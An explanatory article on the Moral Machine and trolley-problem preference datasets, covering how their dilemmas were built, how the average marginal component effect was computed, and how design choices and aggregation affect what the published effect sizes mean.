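# Reanalyses of large moral preference datasets and how well their conclusions held up

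## The datasets and what their authors concluded

A moral preference dataset is a collection of people's answers about which of two or more bad outcomes they would accept. Psychologists have gathered such answers for decades, often from small samples in a handful of countries. From the mid-2010s, research teams could use the web to put the same dilemmas to millions of people around the world, and some researchers hoped the answers could guide the design of machines whose decisions affect human lives.

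The best known of these datasets comes from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016 and asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, reported the main results in *Nature* and put the data online, including individual visitors' anonymised answers. Other researchers have since reused the data. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used the decisions to study which factors people weigh in such cases. More recently, *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) used the Moral Machine's country scores as a benchmark for robots run by language models.

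### What a visitor saw

The data come from the site's Judge mode. A visitor saw two pictures side by side, one for each thing the car could do, and the question "What should the self-driving car do?" In one example from the *Nature* paper, if the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy, die. The visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred and went on to the next dilemma. A button opened a written description for anyone unsure what the icons meant.

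Visitors had to choose between two outcomes and could not ask the car to treat both groups equally or to slow down and stop. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, an article for computer scientists, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) explain that they left out these options on purpose, so that people would have to face a difficult decision. The dilemmas also contained no uncertainty. Everyone in the car's path was sure to die, and the pictures clearly showed who was a child and who was an executive.

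The site generated each dilemma by randomly varying several of nine attributes. Six describe the characters: humans or pets, more or fewer, young or elderly, female or male, fit or "large", and higher or lower social status. The other three describe the situation: whether a group dies if the car stays on course or if it swerves, whether its members are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

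Each session had 13 dilemmas. Two focused on each of the six character attributes, one was entirely random, and the three situational attributes varied throughout. The site drew on 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a criminal and a cat, and could generate about 26 million different dilemmas. Some attributes are narrower than their names suggest. In the published results, for example, "social status" compares executives with homeless people. Awad and colleagues explain this in the supplement to *The Moral Machine Experiment*, where they also state that they do not endorse valuing any human above another.

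At the end of a session, the site showed visitors a summary they could share with friends, comparing their choices with the average of other users. From October 2016 it also invited them to take a survey about their age, gender, income, education, and political and religious views. The team began with an English site and added nine languages between November 2016 and March 2017: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

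The site went viral, and the 2018 paper draws on 39.61 million decisions made by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Of those people, 492,921 completed the survey. The comparison between countries includes only the 130 with at least 100 respondents, and their samples range from 101 people to 448,125. The total of 40 million decisions therefore gives little idea of how much evidence there is for any one country. Respondents also chose to visit the site, so they are a self-selected sample rather than a random sample of any population.

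### From choices to preferences

A single answer reveals little about the reasons behind it. Someone who lets the three elderly pedestrians die in the example above may want to save the boy, disapprove of jaywalking, put passengers first, or prefer that the car keep to its course. Conjoint analysis is a survey method for separating such reasons. The researcher varies several features of the options at random, collects many choices, and infers how much each feature matters. Elderly characters sit in the car in some dilemmas and stand on the crossing in others, sometimes with the green light and sometimes without. Over many answers these other influences balance out, which isolates the effect of age. Most surveys can vary only a few features, because each additional one multiplies the number of answers needed. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues point out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous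 vehicles*, their response to two critics, that the Moral Machine was large enough to vary nine.

The resulting measure, the average marginal component effect (AMCE), is the change in a group's probability of survival when one attribute changes, averaged over the other attributes as the study distributed them. For age the AMCE was 0.49, meaning the younger group's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than the older group's. Since visitors had to save one group or the other, they saved the younger group roughly three times in four. An AMCE of 0 would mean the attribute made no difference on average, and an AMCE of 1 would mean everybody always chose the same way. The preference for letting the car stay on course had an AMCE of 0.06, which corresponds to a split of about 53 to 47.

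### The four conclusions

Awad and colleagues pooled all the answers worldwide and found that the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Visitors also showed clear but weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. In a separate comparison of single characters with an ordinary adult, visitors most often spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. The girl was 15 percentage points more likely to be spared than the adult.

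Differences between individuals looked small. Among the people who had filled in the survey, the authors estimated how each of the nine preferences varied with age, gender, income, education, politics and religion, and every effect was below 0.1. Most notably, men were somewhat less inclined than women to spare female characters, and more religious people were somewhat more inclined to spare humans over pets. The authors gave more weight to the finding that the two halves of the sample never had opposite preferences, however they split it. Men, for example, also preferred to spare women. The authors judged the individual variation theoretically important but "not essential information for policymakers".

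Differences between countries were larger and followed a pattern. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar items into a tree, sorted the countries into three groups. The Western cluster includes North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and various territories with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Southern countries also showed a much weaker preference for humans over pets, and a strong preference for women and for fit characters. Two preferences varied little between countries: a slight one for pedestrians over passengers and a moderate one for people crossing legally.

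The last conclusion is that these country differences are associated with culture and institutions. Visitors from individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger group and the young than visitors from collectivistic ones. People in richer countries and in countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare jaywalkers. People favoured high-status characters more in countries with greater income inequality, and favoured women more in countries where women's health and survival prospects were better. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its Moral Machine answers differed from American ones. These rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.29 to 0.50 and were based on 72 to 122 countries.

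Awad and colleagues did not claim to have found the causes of the correlations, but they offered some guesses. For example, people who live with weak institutions may forgive jaywalkers because they often see rules broken without penalty. They also argued that the data deserved some trust despite the self-selected sample, because the answers correlated with known differences between societies. If those correlations turned out to be fragile, one of the main defences of the whole dataset would weaken.

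### What policymakers were meant to do with the data

The 2018 paper compares its results with the rules that a German ethics commission proposed for automated driving in 2017, which were then the only official guidance of their kind. The commission put human life above animal life, as did Moral Machine visitors. The authors interpreted the rules as leaving open the possibility of sacrificing a few people to save many, and they offered their data as evidence that the public would strongly support doing so. However, the commission wanted to prohibit any distinction by personal features, including age, whereas visitors strongly preferred to save children.

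The authors thought policymakers need not follow public opinion, and they did not conclude that Germany should change its rule. But they argued that any policymakers who give children no special status must be able to explain why, and must expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child. They added that the sample was not guaranteed to be representative, so nobody should treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences".

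Their later statements are firmer. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad and colleagues write that policy experts, not a referendum, should settle ethical trade-offs. Experts might use public preferences to break a tie or to see where a policy will meet resistance. In a footnote they add that the answers are not sufficient on their own to inform the programming of cars. Edmond Awad, who led the design of the site, took the same position in *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in the magazine Behavioral Scientist. The article rejects turning the preferences directly into policy or giving them to engineers as code, and allows them at most a qualitative role in informing experts. It advises governments that want to know how their own citizens would react to run their own studies on representative samples.

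Alongside these cautions, the *Nature* paper makes more ambitious statements. It suggests that its three strongest preferences may be "essential building blocks for machine ethics", though it immediately offers the weaker alternative that they are topics policymakers should consider. Near the end, it describes machine ethics as a chance to agree on right and wrong and then to "make sure that machines, unlike humans, unerringly follow these moral preferences". A reader could take the Moral Machine as a starting point for public discussion or as a first draft of the rules machines should follow.

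Even the cautious use depends on the figures being roughly right. An official who prepares for a backlash over children has to know that the preference for children is real and strong. A government that declines to copy the German rules because its own citizens seem to think differently will have made a mistake if the differences between countries are artefacts.

### The trolley dataset from 42 countries

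The same website produced a second large dataset. From June 2017 its Classic mode offered three versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In each, a runaway railway car is about to kill five people, and a bystander can save them by doing something that kills one other person. In *Switch*, he can divert the car to a side track, where it will kill one person. In *Loop*, the side track leads back towards the five, so diverting the car saves them only because the body of the person on that track stops it. In *Footbridge*, he can push a large person off a bridge into the path of the car, where that person's body will slow it down before it reaches the five.

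Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 people in ten languages. They kept only visitors who had answered all three problems, and only countries with at least 200 such visitors. On average across countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, which the authors took as a sign of basic cognitive processes shared across cultures.

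Acceptance of sacrificing one person to save five varied between countries, and the authors linked this variation to relational mobility, meaning how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Fewer people accepted the sacrifice where relational mobility was low. The proposed explanation is that accepting it makes a person look less trustworthy, and a bad reputation does more harm where friends are hard to replace.

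This second dataset is useful for judging the first because they share only some weaknesses. Both depend on volunteers who found the same website, but the trolley results are simple percentages from three fixed questions. They don't rely on conjoint analysis, so an error specific to the AMCE wouldn't affect them.

### What it means for a conclusion to hold up

A *reanalysis* is a new analysis of existing data. A *replication* collects new data to test whether the result recurs. A *conceptual critique* needs no data. It is an argument that the questions fail to measure what they were meant to measure, or that the answers, even if accurate, should not guide policy. Terminology varies across the sciences. *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (Center for Open Science, 2025) uses "reproducibility" for repeating the same analysis on the same data and "robustness"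 for trying a justifiable alternative analysis on those data, and reanalysis includes both.

In 2020, Scott Claessens and two colleagues reran the country comparison on the existing trolley data, using a different statistical model and including countries with fewer than 200 participants. Relational mobility now predicted acceptance of the sacrifice in Footbridge more strongly than before, but no longer predicted it in Switch or Loop. In *Reply to Claessens et al.*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues granted that this might well be correct, since the experiments that had shown a social cost of endorsing sacrifice all included Footbridge or something like it. They described the two models as distant points in a "multiverse of possible analyses". Neither group disputed the order of the three dilemmas.

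Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts test it independently on the original data. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a narrow tolerance, but 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study and only 2% found an effect in the opposite direction, according to a summary by the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), in *Same Data, Divergent Results*. The average effect also shrank by about a third. The reanalyses therefore look alarming or fairly reassuring depending on whether one compares effect sizes or conclusions.

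One recent project tried to replicate 274 published effects and applied thirteen methods for deciding whether a replication had succeeded. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that at typical sample sizes these methods could not reliably determine success from one original study and one replication.

The Moral Machine's claims need different tests. The claim that people care most about sparing humans, more lives and the young is about ranking. It holds up if those three attributes stay on top in other analyses and samples, even if the AMCE for age turns out well below 0.49. The claim about individuals is about the sign of a preference, so a subgroup that clearly preferred to save the elderly would refute it, but one that merely cared less about age would not. The country clusters hold up if roughly the same countries group together when someone resamples the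 data or changes the procedure's settings. The cultural and institutional correlations must keep their size as well as their sign, because a correlation of 0.4 that shrinks almost to nothing after a reasonable adjustment has failed, even if it stays positive.

The size of the estimates also matters to anyone who wants to use them directly, for instance to set how much weight a car's software gives to age, or to score a language model by its distance from public opinion in a given country. This is the most demanding use of the data because the estimates themselves have to be accurate, not just their order or direction.

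## How millions of choices were turned into effect sizes

The published effect of 0.49 for age is the difference between two percentages, which anyone with the data file can calculate in a line or two of code. Interpreting it is harder, because its meaning depends on which groups the site paired with each other and which dilemmas Awad and colleagues counted for each attribute.

### How the site built a dilemma

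Except in the random dilemmas, the site first chose which of the six character attributes to test and then picked the characters. In a gender dilemma, it drew between one and five female characters and put their male counterparts on the other side, so a girl and a female doctor would face a boy and a male doctor. Age dilemmas paired characters of the same sex from different age groups, so a boy could face a man or an elderly man, and a man could face an elderly man. Fitness dilemmas did the same with large people, ordinary adults and athletes. In all three types, the two groups were the same size and their members differed only in the attribute under test.

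The matching was looser in other dilemmas. Any human could face a dog or a cat, so one visitor might weigh a baby against a cat and another a criminal against a dog. Social status dilemmas drew on three tiers, with homeless people and criminals at the bottom, ordinary adults in the middle, and executives, doctors and pregnant women at the top. Dilemmas with criminals, doctors or pregnant women were later dropped to get a cleaner measure of status, though the paper reports a similar result with them included. For the number of lives, the site put the same group on both sides and added one to four characters of any kind, including cats, to one of them.

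The one random dilemma in each session could have one to five characters of any kind on each side.

The site then drew the three situational attributes at random. Some dilemmas had no crossing signals, so legality was not a factor in them. Each pair of groups could appear in 18 different situations. The supplement to the *Nature* paper counts 1,421,927 possible pairs across the six attributes, and multiplying by 18 gives the total of about 26 million dilemmas.

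More than four fifths of those pairs test the number of lives, because extra characters can be combined in many ways. Only 461 test age. This imbalance did little harm, since the site chose the attribute first and gave each one two dilemmas per session. Roughly six million of the 39.61 million decisions therefore concerned age, an average of about 13,000 per pair. But most of the possible dilemmas about the number of lives never appeared, so no analysis could estimate a separate answer for every dilemma, and each had to use some form of averaging.

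### From a dilemma to two rows of data

*Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023), a data package from a later project that put such dilemmas to chatbots, keeps the original file format and includes a worked example. A car carries a baby in a stroller, a female athlete, a female doctor and a cat. The pedestrians on the crossing are the same four characters plus a male athlete, and they have a green light. If the car stays on course, it hits a barrier and its four passengers die. The visitor chose to make it swerve, which kills the five pedestrians.

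The file stores this decision as two rows with a shared identifier, one for each group:

| Group | Characters | Dies if the car | Legal status | Level | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 4 | stays on course | none | fewer | 1 |
| Pedestrians | 5 | swerves | crossing legally | more | 0 |

Each row describes one group of characters, called a profile in conjoint analysis. Twenty columns count the characters of each kind, and others record the visitor's country, the device and the dilemma's position in the session. The "Saved" column records whether the visitor spared the group. Since the visitor had to spare exactly one of the two groups, each pair of rows contains one 1 and one 0. At first the team forgot to record which attribute each dilemma was meant to test, and later had to infer it from the characters.

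### The AMCE as a difference between two shares

The measure comes from political science, where Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) introduced it in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* to study choices between election candidates and between immigrants applying for admission to the United States. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, reviewed 61 forced-choice studies in six political science journals and found that almost all used it. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) still describes it as one of the most common targets of such research.

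The full definition involves a thought experiment. Take a rich candidate and a particular opponent, and find the probability that voters choose the rich candidate. Make the candidate poor, change nothing else, and find the probability again. The difference is the effect of income in that one contest. Repeat this for every other combination of candidate and opponent, and average the differences according to how often each combination occurs. Nobody can observe the same voter in both versions of the same contest, but random assignment makes this unnecessary. If rich and poor candidates have the same mix of other features and the same mix of opponents, the average effect is simply the difference between how often voters choose each. For age in the Moral Machine, the calculation is:

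**AMCE = share of younger groups spared − share of older groups spared**

*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) and other recent work call each of the two shares a marginal mean, which is the average support for profiles with a given feature, regardless of their other features.

Awad and colleagues calculated the difference with a linear regression:

**Saved = a + b × Young + error**

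Here "Young" is 1 for the younger group's row and 0 for the older group's. The regression picks the values of *a* and *b* that fit the rows best. The best *a* is the average of "Saved" among the older groups, and the best *a* + *b* is the average among the younger ones, so *b* is the AMCE. The predicted probabilities stay between 0 and 1 because the line passes through only two points, both of them observed averages. This avoids a common objection from statisticians to fitting a straight line to yes-or-no answers, which is that it can predict probabilities outside that range. Hainmueller and colleagues stress that the method also needs no theory of how people decide. It works whether they weigh every feature carefully or follow one crude rule.

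For most conjoint studies the calculation ends there. In the Moral Machine it simplifies further, because a younger group always faced an older one. If visitors spared the younger group in a proportion *p* of the age dilemmas, they must have spared the older group in the remaining 1 − *p*:

**AMCE = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1**

Setting 2*p* − 1 equal to 0.49 gives *p* = 0.745, so visitors spared the younger group in about 74.5% of these dilemmas. That could be because about three quarters of visitors always favoured the young or because almost everyone usually did. The 74.5% also combines dilemmas with children facing adults, children facing the elderly and adults facing the elderly, so it doesn't directly measure the preference for saving children that Awad and colleagues discuss in connection with the German rules.

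The two-row format complicates the margin of error. The two rows of a dilemma are mirror images, so the second adds no information, and one visitor's answers tend to resemble each other. An ordinary regression would treat all the rows as independent evidence, so Awad and colleagues followed Hainmueller and colleagues in using standard errors that allow for the connection between rows from the same visitor. *Choice-Level Analysis*, a guide to an alternative method with one row per decision, objects that researchers who use the two-row format have to correct a dependence they created themselves. The objection is fair, but it concerns only the uncertainty around the estimate of 0.49. That uncertainty is tiny, with a standard error of 0.0008 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.488 to 0.492. With a sample this large, random sampling error is almost never a good reason to doubt a worldwide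 result. The better reasons concern who answered, what they saw, and how the analysis combined their answers.

### Three assumptions and how the authors checked them

To treat the difference between the shares as the effect of an attribute, Awad and colleagues relied on three assumptions from Hainmueller and colleagues.

"The Moral Machine experiment" first assumes that earlier dilemmas do not affect later answers. This would fail if, for example, someone who had just sacrificed two women felt obliged to save the next one. Because the site shuffled the order of the dilemmas, the researchers could estimate each AMCE 13 times, once for each position in the session. The estimates differed only slightly in size and agreed in direction. The first dilemma is the most informative, because a new visitor has seen none before it. But because the check uses averages, it would miss a carryover that pushed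 some visitors one way and an equal number the other.

People who played again had already seen the summary of their choices and might have tried to look better the next time. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only each visitor's first complete session. The direction and order of the nine effects stayed the same.

Another assumption was that it makes no difference which outcome appears on the left. The site randomized the positions, and the AMCEs from the left-hand groups were nearly the same as those from the right-hand ones. This is good evidence that the layout did not favour one kind of character. But the comparison can't detect visitors who clicked on the same side every time. They would spare the young in half of the dilemmas, and so pull the effect of age towards zero in both sets of data.

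Finally, the site had to assign the attributes at random. To check that the generator did this, Awad and colleagues calculated the AMCEs with both the proportions they had designed and those in the collected data, and the results were again very similar. The randomization assumption also requires that every combination of attributes the researcher wants to draw conclusions about had some chance of appearing. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their design meets this condition only for the "combinations of interest".

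They also looked at whether visitors had understood the pictures. They found larger effects among people who opened the written description of a dilemma, and concluded that the published figures may be too low. That is plausible, because someone who mistakes an elderly man for an ordinary adult can't act on a preference about age. But visitors chose whether to open the description, and those who did may have been more attentive or had stronger views to start with. Phone users saw one outcome at a time, with smaller characters, but their answers differed only slightly from those of desktop users.

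### Combinations the site never showed

The site gave passengers no legal status because a fully random generator would have produced scenes that make no sense, such as a jaywalking passenger. But some pedestrians were crossing on red, and visitors tended to hold that against them, so pooling all passengers and pedestrians would have mixed the effect of being in the car with the effect of breaking the law. The analysis therefore compared passengers with pedestrians only where there were no signals. To measure the effect of legality, it used only dilemmas with two groups of pedestrians, one crossing on green and the other on red.

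Users of the site also never had to choose between two groups of passengers, because that would have required a second car. In every scenario, one group died if the car stayed on course and the other died if it swerved.

The most consequential restriction was on which characters could face each other. Women always faced men, humans always faced pets, and the same held for the other character attributes. This was unavoidable for the number of lives, because a group can only be larger than a smaller one. Awad and colleagues defend the restriction for age, fitness and status on the grounds that "young" can mean "younger than the other group". They concede that it has no such justification for gender and species; a car could, for example, have to choose between two groups of men.

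The site also showed dilemmas without signals more often than dilemmas with them. An AMCE is an average, so the most common situation affects it most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all age dilemmas had no signals, and that the effect of age was 0.6 without signals and 0.4 with them. The overall effect would be 0.5. If "no signal", "legal" and "illegal" counted equally, the same answers would give 0.47. The analysis corrected for this by giving more weight to rows with a rarer legal status, so that the three levels counted equally. The 74.5% for age therefore describes a rebalanced set of dilemmas, and the raw share may be slightly different.

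Hainmueller and colleagues recommend equal weights as a default, but suggest that researchers could also use real-world frequencies. These would be hard to obtain for the Moral Machine, since nobody knows how often a car has to choose between two groups of people, or how often one of the groups is jaywalking. Equal weights are a reasonable convention, but the resulting AMCEs should not be read as forecasts of what people would want on actual streets.

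### How a different pairing rule would halve five effects

Late in the project, the team added a small number of dilemmas between similar groups, such as women against women. They covered every character attribute except the number of lives. The team left these dilemmas out of the main results and noted that giving them the same weight as the others would have roughly halved the five effects.

Suppose visitors judge 400 dilemmas. A young group faces an old one in 200 of them, both groups are young in 100, and both are old in 100. If visitors have the same preferences as in the real data, they spare the young group in 149 of the mixed dilemmas and the old group in 51. When both groups are the same age, one survives and one dies whatever the visitor chooses. Visitors therefore spare 249 of the 400 young groups (149 + 100), or 62.25%, and 151 of the 400 old groups (51 + 100), or 37.75%. The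 AMCE is the difference between these rates, 0.245, compared with 0.49 when only the mixed dilemmas are counted.

In general, if a share *s* of the dilemmas has the same level of the attribute on both sides, the AMCE equals (1 − *s*) × (2*p* − 1). In the supplement to the 2021 article, Ganter proves a more general version. When an attribute has two equally likely levels and the researcher randomizes each profile separately, the AMCE cannot exceed 0.5, even if every respondent always favors the same level. The maximum rises with more levels, to 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. The same AMCE can therefore reflect a mild preference in one experiment and a unanimous one in another. The drop from 0.49 to 0.245 is about 300 times the standard error, so the precision of the published figure is little help in interpreting it.

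The pairing rule affects some attributes more than others:

| Attribute | Dilemmas that count towards its AMCE | Authors' expectation if like also faced like |
|---|---|---|
| Species, age, gender, fitness, status | Those built to test that attribute | Effect halves |
| Number of lives | Those built to test number | No change |
| Passengers or pedestrians | Passengers against pedestrians, no signals | Effect grows |
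| Legality | Pedestrians on green against pedestrians on red | Effect grows |
| Staying on course or swerving | All | Effect grows |

The last three effects would grow, presumably because visitors who see two similar groups have little else to base a decision on. The number of lives, second in the published results, would then overtake sparing humans over pets. Legality, fourth in the published results just behind age, would need an effect of only 0.245 to overtake age. Age could then drop out of the three preferences that the *Nature* paper describes as possible building blocks for machine ethics.

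Awad and colleagues rightly argue that including dilemmas where five of the attributes could make no difference would be unfair to those five. Their published analysis counts each attribute only in dilemmas where the two groups differ on it. The ranking therefore has a clear meaning, since it orders the attributes by how one-sided the choices were in those dilemmas.

Even so, the published comparison is not entirely fair. In an age dilemma, the two groups differed only in age, so only the situation could also affect the choice. When legality was tested, the group crossing on red and the group crossing on green also differed in species, age, number or some other feature of the characters, except in some of the random dilemmas. If nearly everyone saves a child rather than a dog, the colour of the light can make little difference. This may partly explain why the three situational attributes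 look weaker than the leading character attributes.

The comparisons are also uneven because the contrasts differ in size. Humans and pets are very different beings, while some age dilemmas only set a man against a boy. For the number of lives, separate effects are reported for one to four extra characters, and the overall figure is close to the effect of two. A site that always set one person against five would have found a stronger preference for saving more lives.

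Ganter also warns against ranking attributes that a study did not fully randomize. In the immigration experiment by Hainmueller and colleagues, the effect of occupation applied only to applicants with a college education, while the effect of job plans applied to all applicants. When Ganter compared all the attributes among only college-educated applicants, occupation still mattered more than gender on one measure of importance but not on another. The Moral Machine has the same problem, because its effect for passengers and pedestrians applies to roads without signals, while its effect for legality applies to roads with them.

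The broad contrast between strong and weak preferences still holds. An AMCE of 0.06 for staying on course is small, and a split of 74.5 to 25.5 is large. But the order among attributes of similar strength depends on the design.

### Does incomplete randomization invalidate the results?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *ConjointNet*, which is that the Moral Machine experiment did not follow the fully randomized design that conjoint analysis requires. They mention this only when describing their data and don't develop it. The team, from the Toyota Research Institute, trained a neural network on about 15 million Moral Machine decisions and found that it predicted them better than a standard conjoint model. They used only dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians, which avoids the problem of passengers without a legal status.

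The objection is too strict as a general rule. Hainmueller and colleagues restricted their own immigration experiment so that doctors and research scientists always had at least two years of college. They prove that the estimates remain unbiased if the researcher compares only similar cases, such as occupations among applicants with the same education, and then averages the results. Awad and colleagues used this method for passengers and signals.

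The rule that women always face men links the two groups in a dilemma, not two features of the same group. The original definition compares two versions of a profile against the same opponents, but in gender dilemmas, women and men never face the same opponents. No data exist on what happens when one group changes and the other stays the same. The 2*p* − 1 formula instead measures the effect of swapping the two groups, so that each stands where the other stood.

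Awad and colleagues respond to this kind of concern in their supplement, writing that the restriction does not bias the estimator but "limits the interpretation of the estimated effect to scenarios that follow these restrictions". This justifies reading the figures as a record of what visitors chose when the two kinds of character were in conflict, but not the broader claim that being young raises a person's chance of being spared by 49 percentage points regardless of who else is on the road.

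The site's own random dilemmas show how far apart the two readings can be. In the dilemmas built to test species, the gap between humans and pets was larger than the 49 percentage points for age. In the random dilemmas, where a single character could face between one and five others of any kind, replacing an adult with a cat lowered the chance of being spared by only 16 points. The effect was smaller because a lone character was usually outnumbered, so many visitors would have sacrificed an adult as well.

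Comparisons with other studies therefore need care. *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* used its own dilemma generator, written from the description in the 2018 supplement, so its chatbots saw dilemmas paired by the same rules as those shown to human visitors. A survey that randomized the age of each group separately could find an AMCE of 0.25 among people with exactly the same preferences as Moral Machine visitors. A reader who compared only the two published numbers would wrongly conclude that the survey had failed to replicate the result.

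## What an average effect says about people's preferences

Even an unbiased AMCE averages over both people and dilemmas. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024), a paper on attention and salience in conjoint surveys, starts its definition with a single respondent. Each person has their own effect for an attribute, averaged over all the pairs of profiles the experiment can produce, and the AMCE is the mean of these personal effects. Very different groups of people can therefore produce the same AMCE, and the AMCE for one group can change if its members see a different mix of dilemmas.

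### A majority on the losing side

Suppose that 60% of visitors lean slightly towards women and spare them in 55% of gender dilemmas. The other 40% strongly favour men and spare them 95% of the time, which leaves women only 5%. The overall share of dilemmas in which visitors spare the women is:

**0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.35**

The AMCE for women is then 2 × 0.35 − 1 = −0.30, even though most people in the example prefer to save women. Averaging the personal effects gives the same result. Each member of the majority has an effect of +0.10 and each member of the minority has one of −0.90, so a person in the minority moves the average nine times as far as a person in the majority.

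"Strength" here means how reliably an attribute decides someone's choices, not how much they care about it. Two visitors who always choose to save the child count equally, even if one would be outraged at the child's death and the other forgets about it after clicking.

The reversal doesn't require people to answer erratically either. In 2022 the political scientists Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik made the argument about elections, with voters who have a fixed ranking of all possible candidates. The same reasoning works for pedestrians. Suppose 60% of visitors look first at whether someone is crossing legally and use gender only to break ties, in favour of women. The other 40% always put men first and then look at the law. The table lists how many of the other three kinds of pedestrian each kind would beat:

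| Pedestrian | Beats, for the 60% | Beats, for the 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Woman crossing legally | 3 | 1 |
| Man crossing legally | 2 | 3 |
| Woman crossing illegally | 1 | 0 |
| Man crossing illegally | 0 | 2 |

In the majority's ranking, women beat an average of 2 others and men beat an average of 1. In the minority's ranking, women beat an average of 0.5 and men beat an average of 2.5. Weighting the two rankings 60 to 40 gives women an average of 1.4 and men an average of 1.6, so men score higher overall. Yet 60% of visitors would save a woman over a man whenever both are crossing legally or both are crossing illegally.

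An option's Borda score, named after a voting system that awards points by rank, is the number of rivals it beats. Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik proved that the AMCE is proportional to the difference between average Borda scores, provided the experiment draws all attributes independently and with equal probability. With four kinds of pedestrian, the difference of −0.2 corresponds to an AMCE of −0.05. If women always faced men, as on the Moral Machine, the AMCE would be −0.10. The sign of an AMCE can therefore be the opposite of the majority's preference. The three critics concluded that the measure provides little information about the questions political scientists usually want to answer.

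### What the AMCE's defenders reply

The three inventors of the AMCE and a colleague accepted the mathematics but not the conclusion. They pointed out that every average effect combines direction and strength. For example, a drug that saves a few lives but gives most patients a mild headache can have a good average effect.

The AMCE's defenders argue that this combination is what researchers should want when studying elections. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so a preference affects the result only if it is strong enough to outweigh the others. In their example, most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if nothing else separated the two, but hardly anyone would vote on that basis. Counting how many voters hold this preference would make handedness look decisive, whereas its AMCE would be close to zero. However people's preferences are structured,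 the AMCE measures an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected share of the vote. In the defenders' review of 82 articles on voting, 87% used vote shares or their individual-level equivalent as a main outcome.

They also warn against reading an AMCE as the share of people who prefer an attribute or as the change in a candidate's chance of winning. The first example above shows how much these can differ. Women receive only 35% of the votes, even though 60% of visitors lean towards them. If visitors behaved the same way in every gender dilemma, women would lose every majority vote.

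This is a good defence of the AMCE in election research, but it applies only partly to the Moral Machine. Ganter distinguishes two uses of conjoint experiments, finding out what respondents prefer and estimating how an attribute changes an option's chance of selection, and argues that the right quantity depends on the use. Awad and colleagues set out to learn what the public expects of self-driving cars, which is closer to the first use. The vote-share reading still has a practical use. A car that always spared the younger group would have gone against about 25.5% of visitors' choices in age dilemmas. An official could use that number to anticipate complaints, but couldn't tell from it whether the same quarter of the public would object each time.

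The handedness argument is also weaker here because the two groups in a gender dilemma differ only in gender and their situation on the road. Someone who hardly cares about gender may still decide by it because they have little else to base the choice on, so a trivial preference could produce a large AMCE. In real elections, other differences between the candidates would outweigh that preference.

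A large average marginal component effect (AMCE) for age doesn't show that age outweighs the characters' other features. Visitors could face a choice between one child and three elderly people only in the one random dilemma in each session.

### The mix of dilemmas behind the average

Suppose that being young raises a pedestrian's chance of being spared by 0.6 if they are crossing lawfully, but by only 0.2 if they are not. An experiment that gives both cases equal weight finds an average effect of 0.4. On a road where 90% of pedestrians cross lawfully, the average is:

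**0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56**

If the effect of saving the larger group were 0.5 both in the experiment and on the road, it would rank above the effect of youth in the experiment and below it on the road, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Weights matter only when the effect varies between situations and the experiment's mix of situations differs from the one of interest. In this example, the effect differs by 0.4 between the two cases and the share of lawful pedestrians differs by 0.4 between the experiment and the road, so the average effect shifts by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) derives the general version of this result for any number of attributes. It also reviews articles published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018. In 88% of them, the researchers made every level of every attribute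 equally likely, and fewer than 4% of conjoint studies gave a theoretical reason in the main text for their choice of distribution.

To see how much this matters in practice, they reanalysed an experiment by Ono and Burden on whether voters discriminate against women. In the original, 1,583 respondents each judged ten pairs of fictional candidates who varied in 13 attributes. Being a woman lowered a presidential candidate's support by 2.42 percentage points but a congressional candidate's by only 0.09.

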